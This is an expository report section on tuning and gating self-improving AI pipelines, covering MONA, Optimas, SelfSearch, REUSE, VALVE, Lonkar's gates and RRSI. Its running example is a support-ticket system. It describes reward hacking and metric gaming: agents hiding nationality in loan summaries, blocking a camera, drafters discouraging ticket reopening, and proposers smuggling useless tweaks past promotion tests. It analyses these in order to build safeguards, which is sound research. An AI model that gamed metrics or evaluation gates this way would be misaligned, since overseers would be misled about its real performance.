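MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition. In the coding environment this did no harm, because the extra reward came from trivial tests. The more serious drawback is that the method can miss good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour people could mostly still detect and patch.

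The MONA paper also proves that if the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after it, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert. A drafter tuned to a support lead's judgement could therefore outperform the lead, at least if the judgement is accurate and the optimization is perfect.

With an imperfect overseer, the loss in performance may be much larger. Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from a classifier trained on examples, and the best run showed no cheating but reached the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to short training, since these pilots ran for 768 to 3,072 steps and the original experiments for about a million. The absence of cheating also means little, because the agent had little chance to learn the cheat in so few steps. The original experiments show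 that a bad overseer can be worse than none, because the agent blocked the camera more often with very noisy approval than with no approval.

### Local rewards that learn from the outcome

Writing checks by hand takes work, and staff may not know which drafts suit the modules that come after. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, learn the local checks from data instead. For a given component, their system Optimas runs the pipeline up to that point and samples two outputs for the same input. It then runs the remaining components several times on each output and averages the final scores. The output with the higher average, $y_k^+$, becomes the preferred one of the pair. A language model learns a local reward $r_k$ from many such pairs by minimizing

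$$-\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the other.

Optimas can then tune a component without running the whole pipeline on every candidate. For example, it ranks prompts by their average local reward, and it uses reinforcement learning where a component's weights can change. It keeps a change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set. After each accepted change, it updates the local rewards with a small batch of new pairs, because changing one component alters the inputs the others receive and how their outputs affect the final result.

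Wu and colleagues built one pipeline for each of five tasks and, in most cases, gave the competing optimizers similar numbers of full runs. The scores below are on a 100-point scale. F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, and mean reciprocal rank is higher when the right result is nearer the top of a list.

| Task | Measure | Untuned pipeline | Best rival optimizer | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
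| Product recommendation (Amazon) | Accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search (STaRK-Prime) | Mean reciprocal rank | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation (BigCodeBench) | Pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieves an average relative gain of 11.9 percent over the best baseline, but on the Amazon and BigCodeBench tasks they did not use the highest competing score. Using it lowers the average to about 10.6 percent. The Amazon gain is also smaller than the spread between runs of the untuned pipeline. Optimas still came first on all five tasks.

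While tuning a component, Optimas scores it only on its own input and output, as $L_k$ does. The labels behind that score still come from the end of the pipeline, so it reflects the final outcome. Wu and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the configuration that maximizes a component's ideal local reward also maximizes the final score, given the other components. This suits their aim of raising the final score with fewer full runs. But a local reward with this property rewards a component for steering the others, just as the end-to-end score does.

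In the support pipeline, Optimas might compare two drafts that are identical except that one includes the sentence "Most customers find that this settles the matter." If simulated customers reopen fewer tickets after reading that sentence, Optimas uses the pair to train the local reward to score drafts like it higher. The drafter then learns to discourage replies, even though ticket closure is not an explicit part of its own score.

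Farquhar and colleagues tried something very similar on the loan task, where a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer and not on its consequences, and by that test Optimas isn't local.

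Optimas's results include a harmless example of the final metric leaking into a single component's instructions through its local reward. On the question-answering task, the local reward came to favour short answers, and the tuned prompt limited their length. Wu and colleagues trace this preference to the final metric, the F1 score, though it may also suit users.

Some protection remains because Optimas changes one component at a time. If a scheme requires both the drafter and the router to adopt a new code word, the search will usually miss it, since neither change helps alone. The search can still exploit another module's existing behavior, as the loan agent did with the frozen model. Each training pair also covers a single ticket, so training on these pairs doesn't reward a reply for making later tickets easier. The validation score could reward this if the pipeline keeps memory between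 tickets.

A learned reward could stay local if its labels came from another source. For example, support staff could compare pairs of drafts before anyone knows how the tickets ended. The learned check would still be efficient, but it would lose its link to the final score. That link is imperfect, as Optimas's rewards picked the better output of a pair 78 percent of the time on average, from 65 percent on PubMedQA to 91 percent on BigCodeBench.

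### Searching with no outcome score

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tests whether a search can improve an agent without using benchmark tasks or outcome scores. The agent edits a copy of its own code, while the model's weights stay fixed. It reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls and failures, then picks a weakness, changes the code and runs its own checks. The edited version carries out the next session. Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records. One has instructions to add capabilities, and the other to get better at changing course.

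Yang and colleagues then tested the last agent of each line on 120 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model family | Initial agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
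| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The average of the two lines beat the initial agent in all six settings, but some margins were tiny. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6, one agent solved three more tasks than the initial agent and the other solved no additional tasks. Yang and colleagues ran one search per model family, so it is unclear how often the method would succeed.

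They also ran two searches that scored each revision on ten development tasks. On fresh tasks, the agents from SelfSearch did about as well as the score-guided ones or slightly better in most comparisons. SelfSearch cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6, compared with $7.53 to $12.35 for the score-guided searches, and $4.03 with DeepSeek, compared with $7.90 to $8.59. The budgets did not match, and ten tasks give a score-guided search little information. Still, a useful part of the gain evidently came from the agent's own failed edits and truncated outputs, which a team can observe without knowing the task outcomes.

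Removing the outcome score did not make these agents bounded. The GPT-5.6 agents worked under a prompt that asked for "greater ability to improve agents, including itself", and they could edit everything except the runtime, which fixed the model and the resource limits and kept the records. They mostly built ordinary tools for searching text and viewing parts of files. They also built a tool for reading the records of earlier editing sessions. It helped with later edits, but neither final agent used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. Although harmless, the tool contributed nothing to the service, so it would have earned no credit under a local specification.

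### When good parts combine badly

The main objection to local tuning is that modules can each meet their specification and still fail together. Wu and colleagues motivate Optimas partly by noting that an upstream component may lack information about which inputs work well for the component after it. In the support pipeline, the retriever might return five relevant articles, two of them for an older version of the product. The drafter takes every claim from the articles, the checker finds no policy breach, and the router sends the reply, so the customer gets instructions for the wrong version.

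Let $F_k$ be the event that module $k$ fails its check on a ticket, and $G$ the event that every module passes but the customer's problem remains. Then

$$\Pr(\text{problem remains}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{4}\Pr(F_k) + \Pr(G)$$

If each module fails on 5 percent of tickets, the sum contributes at most 20 points. Tuning the modules can shrink the sum, but it does not directly reduce $\Pr(G)$, the gap in the specifications. Tuning may widen that gap if a module meets its checks in a new way that the next module handles badly.

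Interface tests check for this gap between neighbouring modules. The team runs the retriever and drafter together on recorded tickets, and staff read the replies. Once they notice the wrong version, they can add a check to the retriever's specification that every article matches the customer's product. The failure then counts under $F_k$, so tuning can reduce it. The team should also record the drafter's inputs again whenever the retriever changes, because the old recordings no longer show what the drafter will receive.

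Tests on pairs will miss some mismatches, so the team also needs one final check, in which it runs the assembled pipeline on held-out tickets and staff judge whether each problem was solved. A failure blocks the release, and engineers look for the faulty interface, but the result never goes to the proposer. If the team builds 20 pipelines and releases the best one, it is selecting on outcomes again, but that choice adds at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about outcomes to the design. Optimas applies its validation test to every change, so far more of this information can enter the design.

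The final check can reject a bad combination but can't find a better one. If the drafter works best with two articles and the retriever's specification requires five, an end-to-end search would probably discover the mismatch, while local tuning would miss it unless someone thought to test for it. The experiments with MONA and Optimas don't measure how much performance is lost this way. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on short tasks with a built-in way to cheat, and the local rewards that Wu and colleagues use in Optimas already contain the outcome.

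## Leaving the search open and testing every change

Narrow search spaces and module-by-module tuning exclude designs that nobody thought to allow or to write a check for. Some developers of automated search find this too restrictive. They let the proposer write any code, but a candidate replaces the current version only if a test shows progress.

### The case for an open search

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent that *Hyperagents* used for comparison, is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, who built the Darwin version, argue that nobody can find such proofs for most changes to real software, so a system should test each change on benchmarks. They also argue against always building on the current best agent, because a mediocre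 one may contain a tool that a much better descendant needs. Their system keeps an archive of earlier agents and sometimes builds on a weak one. They report that its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 percent, helped by better editing tools and a form of peer review that the search produced.

Lee and colleagues kept the outer loop of Meta-Harness simple for a related reason. The proposer decides what to inspect and change, so the search should improve as coding agents improve, whereas a hand-written search procedure would remain limited by the skill of the people who wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia found that searches over code far outperformed a search over text rules on software repairs, which also supports leaving the search open.

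If people cannot list the good designs in advance, they cannot list the bad ones either, so only the test can stop a bad candidate. It must still do so after the search has used it hundreds of times.

### How a reused test set misleads

A false promotion is an adopted change that does not improve performance on the kind of task the test set represents. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three causes: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks.

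Picking the candidate with the highest score favours lucky candidates. Suppose the support-ticket company tests eight candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each gets a different result from the incumbent on 20 of the 200 tickets. The difference between a candidate's score and the incumbent's has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the candidates' luck is independent, the best of the eight will score about 3.2 points higher than the incumbent on average.

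Testing more changes makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If a test approves a useless change 5 percent of the time, it has a 64 percent chance of approving at least one in 20 independent attempts.

Standard corrections for multiple tests handle both problems. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of comparisons. Twenty rounds of eight candidates make 160 comparisons, so if the tolerated rate is 0.05, each comparison has to pass at a level of 0.05/160, or about 0.0003.

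The correction fails once earlier results shape later candidates. Suppose the drafter's prompt leaves 25 harmless choices open, such as "Hi" or "Hello", and switching any one of them changes the outcome of four tickets in a random direction, with a different four for each switch. None of the switches helps on average. The search tries each one separately, then writes a candidate containing every switch that beat the incumbent, about eight of the 25. The combined candidate wins about 25 tickets that the incumbent lost and loses about six that it won, a gain of more than nine points. A candidate fixed in advance would do this well by luck with a probability of about 0.0004. A Bonferroni correction for all 26 comparisons sets the threshold at 0.0019, so the combined candidate passes, although its true gain is zero.

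As with the finite-choice bound, the count has to include every candidate the search might have written, not only the comparisons it made. The search assembled its last candidate from the earlier answers, and with different answers it would have assembled another of the $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, combinations. Dividing 0.05 by 34 million gives a significance threshold of about $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, which the candidate does not meet.

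A real proposer is less systematic than this. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark reuse often produces less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

### Two ways to reuse a held-out set

In 2015 two groups published algorithms that let people consult a held-out set repeatedly. Both limit what each answer reveals.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed Thresholdout in *The reusable holdout*. It needs a search set $X$, which the proposer may study freely, and a held-out set $Y$, which it may consult only through the algorithm. The team sets a tolerance $T$, a noise level, and a budget $B$ for the number of times the algorithm may reveal a result from $Y$. For each candidate $H$, the algorithm then does the following:

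1. Compute the average scores $S_X(H)$ and $S_Y(H)$.
2. Compare the gap $|S_X(H) - S_Y(H)|$ with $T$ plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return $S_X(H)$, which the proposer could have worked out without help.
4. If the gap is larger, return $S_Y(H)$ plus fresh noise, and reduce $B$ by one.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

Suppose the search fits the 25 harmless choices to the search set, and the combined candidate scores 64 there but about 55 on held-out tickets, the same as the incumbent. With a tolerance of 4 points, Thresholdout would probably return something near 55, and the apparent gain would disappear. If a candidate scored 62 on the search set and 61 on held-out tickets, Thresholdout would return 62, revealing only that the two scores are close.

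The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any single ticket in $Y$ barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. The search therefore learns too little about individual tickets to fit its candidates to them. The number of held-out tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget $B$, so a team can ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. But with only 200 tickets, a single ticket moves the average by half a point, and masking that effect would take noise several times larger, which is as large as the gains the company hopes to find.

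Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit again and again and adjust their entries to the public leaderboard. It needs no noise, only a step size $\eta$. Let $R_{t-1}$ be the best score published so far. For each new entry, the Ladder publishes

$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_Y(H_t) \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } S_Y(H_t) > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

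An entrant whose score rises by less than a step sees the old number again and cannot tell whether the change helped a little or hurt a lot. A step of 5 points would defeat the trick with the 25 choices, because each switch moves the score by at most two points and the entrant would see the same number for all 25.

The Ladder protects against misleading scores by limiting how many ways the leaderboard can develop. From a starting score of 55, a step of 5 points allows at most nine published improvements, so over 200 submissions the leaderboard can develop in about $2 \times 10^{15}$ ways. The finite-choice bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 35. With 10,000 tickets, the bound keeps every candidate's score within about 4.7 points of its true average, however cleverly the proposer uses the leaderboard. The drawback is that the Ladder's answers are coarse. Blum and Hardt's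 guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times as many for a single test on fresh data.

### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues apply the same counting to self-modifying systems in a procedure called REUSE, and return even less information. The proposer may use any model, any method and any amount of development data. From the evaluation set it learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion in each round. A round goes like this:

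1. The proposer writes $K$ candidates, using development data and the earlier promotion decisions.
2. REUSE runs every candidate and the incumbent on the same $n$ evaluation tasks.
3. For each candidate it counts the tasks that only the candidate solved, $n_+$, and the tasks that only the incumbent solved, $n_-$. Tasks on which they agree drop out.
4. It computes the probability that $n_+ + n_-$ tosses of a fair coin would give at least $n_+$ heads.
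5. If that probability is small enough for at least one candidate, it promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

"Small enough" depends on the error budget. Suppose the search has reached round $t$ with $p$ earlier promotions. Those promotions could have fallen in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories are possible. Each history leads to its own incumbent and its own $K$ new candidates, and none of these depends on the evaluation tasks in any other way. For each fixed history, an ordinary test is therefore valid. With $K$ candidates per history, the number of possible tests at this point is $N_{t,p} = K \cdot K^p \binom{t-1}{p}$. REUSE sets aside a share $w_t v_p$ of the total error $\alpha$ for them and divides it equally:

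$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{w_t\, v_p}{N_{t,p}}\,\alpha, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \qquad v_p = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

The weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ divide the error budget $\alpha$ over rounds and promotion counts. Each set sums to at most 1, so the error probabilities over all histories add up to at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement in the expected score.

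The budget shrinks quickly. Take eight candidates per round, round 20 and three earlier promotions. Then $w_{20} = 1/420$, $v_3 = 1/20$, $\binom{19}{3} = 969$ and $8^4 = 4096$, so

$$\delta_{20,3} = \frac{0.05}{420 \times 20 \times 969 \times 4096} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect. If the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a share $d$ of tasks, it is approximately

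$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With $d = 0.1$, this gives 5.3 points for 2,000 tasks and 2.4 points for 10,000. In round 1 the bar is 2.7 and 1.2 points, respectively, so it roughly doubles over 20 rounds.

The formula breaks down for the company's 200 tickets, but the coin-toss test shows the problem directly. REUSE allocates half of $\delta$ to the promotion test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. In round 20, a candidate would need at least 41 wins over the incumbent to pass, even with no losses. In round 1, the refund candidate that raised the score from 110 to 124 would pass if it had gained 14 tickets and lost none, but not if it had gained 20 and lost six. It would also have to be tested on tickets the proposer had never seen, since the proposer wrote it after reading the failures on these 200.

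Some of this strictness is unavoidable, because promotion decisions leak information too. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that attaches a useless tweak to a real improvement slightly too small to win promotion without luck. A promotion then reveals that the tweak happened to suit the evaluation set. The proposer collects enough of these lucky tweaks and combines them into one candidate with no real gain, and the test promotes it. Sun and colleagues prove that, for large evaluation sets and long searches, this attack almost certainly succeeds against a class of tests whose bar rises too slowly with the number of promotions. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every pass/fail test.

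### What the REUSE experiment measured

Sun and colleagues ran searches of 200 rounds, with eight candidates per round. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a program that predicts forest cover from 54 measurements of a plot of land. The researchers ran each search 30 times with different random seeds, then estimated true performance on 50,000 examples that no search had used. The table gives the results for evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. Gains are in percentage points over the starting program, and false promotions are totals over the 30 runs.

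| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run (2,000) | False promotions (2,000) | Final gain (2,000) | False promotions (10,000) | Final gain (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Imitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 | 18 | 4.03 |
| Separate 5 percent test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
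| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while the rule that simply took the best score made 75. The two searches ended level, so those false promotions did almost no lasting harm. Most were small steps backward that later changes made up for. The clearer benefit of REUSE is that it made 97 promotions instead of 390, which leaves people far fewer changes to review, although each one may bundle several edits.

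REUSE's large gain over Bonferroni in the table probably owes much to a drafting step that Bonferroni did not have. REUSE first built up a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the evaluation set only when it looked clearly better on those examples. In a later check with ten seeds, it consulted the 2,000-example evaluation set 4.3 times per run on average. If a search submits one candidate at a time, the fourth submission after three promotions has an error budget of about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, far larger than the $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ of the worked example. Bonferroni tested all eight candidates in every round at a level of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that consulted the evaluation set every round. It made 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than Bonferroni's 1.3 and 6.5.

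Bonferroni also made no false promotions, although it does not account for the effect of earlier results on later candidates. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that this effect, which REUSE was designed to control, did any damage.

In a separate experiment, the evaluation step did matter when development data were scarce. With only 500 development examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine useless or harmful candidates that reached the evaluation set. When the researchers removed the evaluation test, five of ten runs made false promotions, six in total.

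The proposer chose values for eleven settings of a standard classifier, not an agent pipeline, and this search space is narrow compared with that of Meta-Harness. Sun and colleagues name coding agents as the next step.

### Gates for agents

*VALVE* is more like the pipelines this report covers. In *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent work through about 1,000 tasks in each of four software repositories. The agent attempts each task three times, and when some attempts succeed and others fail, the model writes down lessons from the difference. VALVE adds these lessons to the agent's permanent memory only if they raise the score on a fixed set of 50 other tasks by at least 2 points.

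Averaged over three models and four repositories, the agents solved 63.9 percent of separate test tasks before learning, 64.9 percent after learning without the gate, and 78.9 percent after learning with it. Without the gate, agents lost more of their early progress, ending 6.1 points below their peak compared with 1.5 points with the gate, and their memory was 11 times larger.

The gate evidently helped, but its guarantee is much weaker than its results. Li and colleagues count possible acceptance histories much as REUSE does. With 100 proposals, 95 percent confidence and the variance they assume for their test set, their formula guarantees only that the third accepted change, if it just clears the 2-point margin, lowers the score by no more than about 22 points. A panel of 50 tasks cannot support a stronger guarantee. Their better evidence comes from a separate set of 100 tasks used for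 neither the lessons nor the gate.

A team can avoid the problem of reuse by drawing fresh tasks for every decision. Under the conditions of the worked example, a coin-toss test with a Bonferroni correction for 160 comparisons needs about 650 fresh tasks to detect a gain of 5 points. If the eight candidates in a round share these tasks, 20 rounds use about 13,000, whereas REUSE achieves almost the same sensitivity with 2,000.

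Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires even more. Every candidate gets its own fresh sample, and a second sample checks whether the everyday evaluator overrates that candidate relative to a trusted reference, such as a panel of human judges. For the twentieth candidate, with two tests and an overall error of 5 percent, the planning formula gives about 35,000 tasks per test to confirm a gain that exceeds the required minimum by 5 points. The second sample raises the total to about 600,000. Lonkar describes the formula as conservative, and a sharper inequality would reduce these numbers a lot. In simulated campaigns where the evaluator overrated every candidate by 25 points, a gate without the second sample accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, and the full gate did so in none. Lonkar did not test the gate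 on a real agent.

Some obstacles remain even with fresh data. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a candidate gains on tasks that the incumbent failed and whether it changes results on tasks that the incumbent solved. Each adoption changes which tasks are in each group, so the team has to refresh its reference data every time. The rule also stops confirming improvements once the success rate is high enough, because it counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss. Suppose each task is either solved or failed, the permitted change is 5 percent, and measurement errors add up to 4 points. Once the pipeline solves about 91 percent of tasks, the remaining failures are too few to outweigh the permitted change and the errors, so the rule can't confirm even a real improvement. A modified rule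 that measures each candidate's actual losses can confirm improvements beyond that point.

### A split that was too small

Even a sensible procedure can mislead teams that skip these calculations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tuned a pipeline that looks for missing information in AI-written clinical notes. It lists the facts established in a consultation and checks whether each appears in the note. They used GEPA to rewrite the checker's prompt, with 45 consultations to learn from, 20 to decide which rewrites to keep, and 47 for one final test. The score was the share of cases in which the checker gave a note with a missing fact a lower rating than the same note with the fact included, counting ties as half.

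The winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations. On the other 47 it did 2.3 points worse than the prompt it was meant to replace, with an interval from 7.4 points worse to 2.7 points better. The original gain came from eight wins and three losses, and chance alone produces a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, 23 percent of the time. Fox and colleagues conclude that there was never good evidence of a real effect for the final test to overturn. Even in its first round, with a single candidate, REUSE would have required a one-sided p-value below 0.00625, and eight wins against three give 0.11.

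Another prompt, for a judge that reads the whole note in one call, met a decision rule fixed in advance but then gained only 0.4 points on the held-out consultations. The sample was too small to tell the prompts apart, so fixing the rule beforehand had not helped.

### Real gains in the wrong number

All of these tests check whether a score gain will carry over to fresh tasks, so they don't detect metric exploitation. If closing tickets instantly raised the closure rate by 20 points on 2,000 evaluation tickets, the change would pass REUSE in any of the first 20 rounds, and the resulting certificate would be correct because the closure rate would also rise on fresh tickets.

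A strict test may even favour exploits. In round 20, after three earlier promotions, REUSE requires a measured gain of 5.3 points on 2,000 tickets, so it will usually reject a real improvement of 3 points. An exploit such as closing tickets instantly passes easily. When real improvements are small and exploits produce large gains, raising the threshold rejects more real improvements than exploits. The company can lower the threshold by testing on more tickets, but then more of both will pass.

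The customer memory also violates the coin-toss calculation's assumption that each ticket is an independent sample. If the pipeline remembers customers, one ticket's outcome affects the next, and ten tickets from one customer carry less information than ten from strangers. Lonkar warns about this for tests that draw several cases from one user session and recommends sampling whole clusters. For the company, this means treating each customer's full history as a single test case. The test would then measure the memory's effect correctly, and the memory would pass if it kept customers from reopening tickets.

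Lonkar's comparison with a trusted evaluator can catch some exploits. If support staff judged whether each problem was solved, closing tickets instantly would score well on the everyday metric and badly with the staff, and the gate would subtract the difference. Lonkar also protects named capabilities by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent. Without the fixed reference, a gate that allowed a 2-point loss against each new incumbent could let a capability fall by 20 points over ten adoptions. Mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions and data access, are separate from the score, so no gain in score can make up for failing one.

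These protections cover only what someone has specified. Lonkar states that the guarantee does not show that the trusted evaluator measures the right thing, or that an agent's unmeasured actions do no harm. A pipeline that offers small credits to the customers who complain most persistently could satisfy the staff, keep within its permissions and improve the closure rate on fresh customers. It would then pass all of these tests unless the company also measured who gets the credits.

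## Charging for cost, complexity and scope

An acceptance test based only on closure rate treats a one-line edit the same as an edit that adds three modules if both raise the rate equally. The proposer works from failures, which usually suggest additions, such as another instruction or a further check of the draft. Removing a useless instruction leaves the score unchanged, and a tie keeps the incumbent, so the instruction stays. Every leftover part uses tokens on each ticket and gives reviewers more to read. It also gives later rounds more pieces to connect, which is how the invented customer memory came about.

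A penalty on each addition steers the search toward smaller pipelines. Drexler's argument that optimization removes unneeded abilities depends on such penalties, both for resource use and for unintended effects on people. Harness searches have so far done much more to address resource use than unintended effects.

### How RRSI charges for growth

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows regularization from statistics, where a penalty keeps a fitted model simpler than the data alone would make it. Its proposer may edit any part of the harness, but there are limits on how much it can change at once and on which changes survive.

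In each round the proposer drafts a pool of small edits and bundles some of them into two candidates. An edit budget caps the size of a bundle. In round $t$ of $T$, a candidate may contain at most

$$b_t = \left[\, b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right) \right]$$

edits, rounded to a whole number. For office work, Xia and colleagues set $b_{\max} = 3$, $b_{\min} = 1$ and $T = 20$, so a candidate may combine three edits at the start, two at the halfway point and one at the end. A large bundle can fit more quirks of the search set, and nobody can tell which of its edits raised the score. The search also logs what each edit was meant to achieve and how the score and cost changed, so that the proposer doesn't keep retrying failed ideas. If three rounds bring no progress beyond noise, one of the two candidates must try a part of the harness that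 the search hasn't yet touched.

Before a candidate is scored, a critic (another language model) reads the changed code. It rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark, and edits that add code that serves no purpose. A rejected candidate is never scored, so an inflated score cannot lead later rounds to build on it. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a similar check. It is unclear how much the critic contributes. In the coding run it screened 38 candidates and rejected one, because the proposer had misidentified the component it changed.

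A candidate that passes the critic then has to clear a noise floor. Xia and colleagues run the unchanged harness several times and measure how far its scores differ, which gives a tolerance $\delta$. With $S^*$ as the best score so far, a candidate $H'$ needs

$$\hat{S}(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

Comparing against the best score rather than the incumbent's stops the search from accepting many small losses that each look like noise but add up. The tolerance covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. It ignores luck in the choice of tasks, which the smallest detectable gain in REUSE accounts for.

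The cost rule compares the gain with the growth in tokens. Let $\Delta S$ be the candidate's gain over the incumbent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta C$ the relative change in tokens per task. If $\Delta S > \delta$, the candidate must satisfy

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$$

For office work, $\beta_0$ is 0.10 and $\beta_1$ is 35.4, so a one-percentage-point gain allows up to 45 percent more tokens.

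Suppose the support-ticket incumbent closes 124 of the 200 tickets and uses 10,000 tokens on each. A candidate has the drafter write three replies and a new module pick the best. It closes 129 tickets and uses 22,000 tokens on each. If repeated runs of the incumbent differ by at most three tickets, $\delta$ is 0.015, and the gain of 0.025 counts because it is larger. The company uses the office-work settings, so the allowance is $0.10 + 35.4 \times 0.025 = 0.985$, or 98.5 percent. The rule rejects the candidate because its token use grew by 120 percent. A version that writes two replies, closes 128 tickets and uses 17,000 tokens on each passes, because its token use grew by 70 percent and its allowance is 81 percent.

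If the gain lies within the noise, a candidate has to earn its place in another way:

$$w_s \Delta S - w_c \Delta C + w_n \nu > 0$$

The weights $w_s$, $w_c$ and $w_n$ are fixed for the run. A candidate can pass by saving tokens or by adding a type of structural component that no accepted edit has used. The term $\nu$ counts these new types. In the first coding round, the search rejected a candidate that gained 1.69 points and raised cost by 26.1 percent, because the gain was no larger than the noise tolerance.

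Finally, RRSI prunes by listing for the proposer any component whose edits have produced no measured gain over the last four rounds. The proposer is asked to remove it, and the removal then competes as an ordinary candidate.

### What the charges bought

Xia and colleagues ran the search on 120 legal tasks from Harvey LAB, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fixed model. They then tested the result on 40 held-out tasks from the same benchmark and on three benchmarks of professional work that the search did not use: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. "Unseen average" in the table is the mean of those three.

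| Version | Search set | Held-out legal tasks | Unseen average | Tokens per trial (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before search | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unregularized search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Unregularized search scored highest on the search set but gained only 0.6 points on the unseen benchmarks, and used 2.4 times as many tokens as the original harness. RRSI gained 3.9 points on the unseen benchmarks with 36 percent fewer tokens than unregularized search. The largest gain was 4.7 points, on JobBench. A second run of the full method reached an unseen average of 43.7, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one lucky search.

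Removing either group of limits raised the search-set score and lowered the unseen average. The limits on acceptance account for most of the token savings. But Xia and colleagues never removed the cost rule alone, so we can't separate its effect from that of the other acceptance limits. They also don't report repeat runs for the reduced versions.

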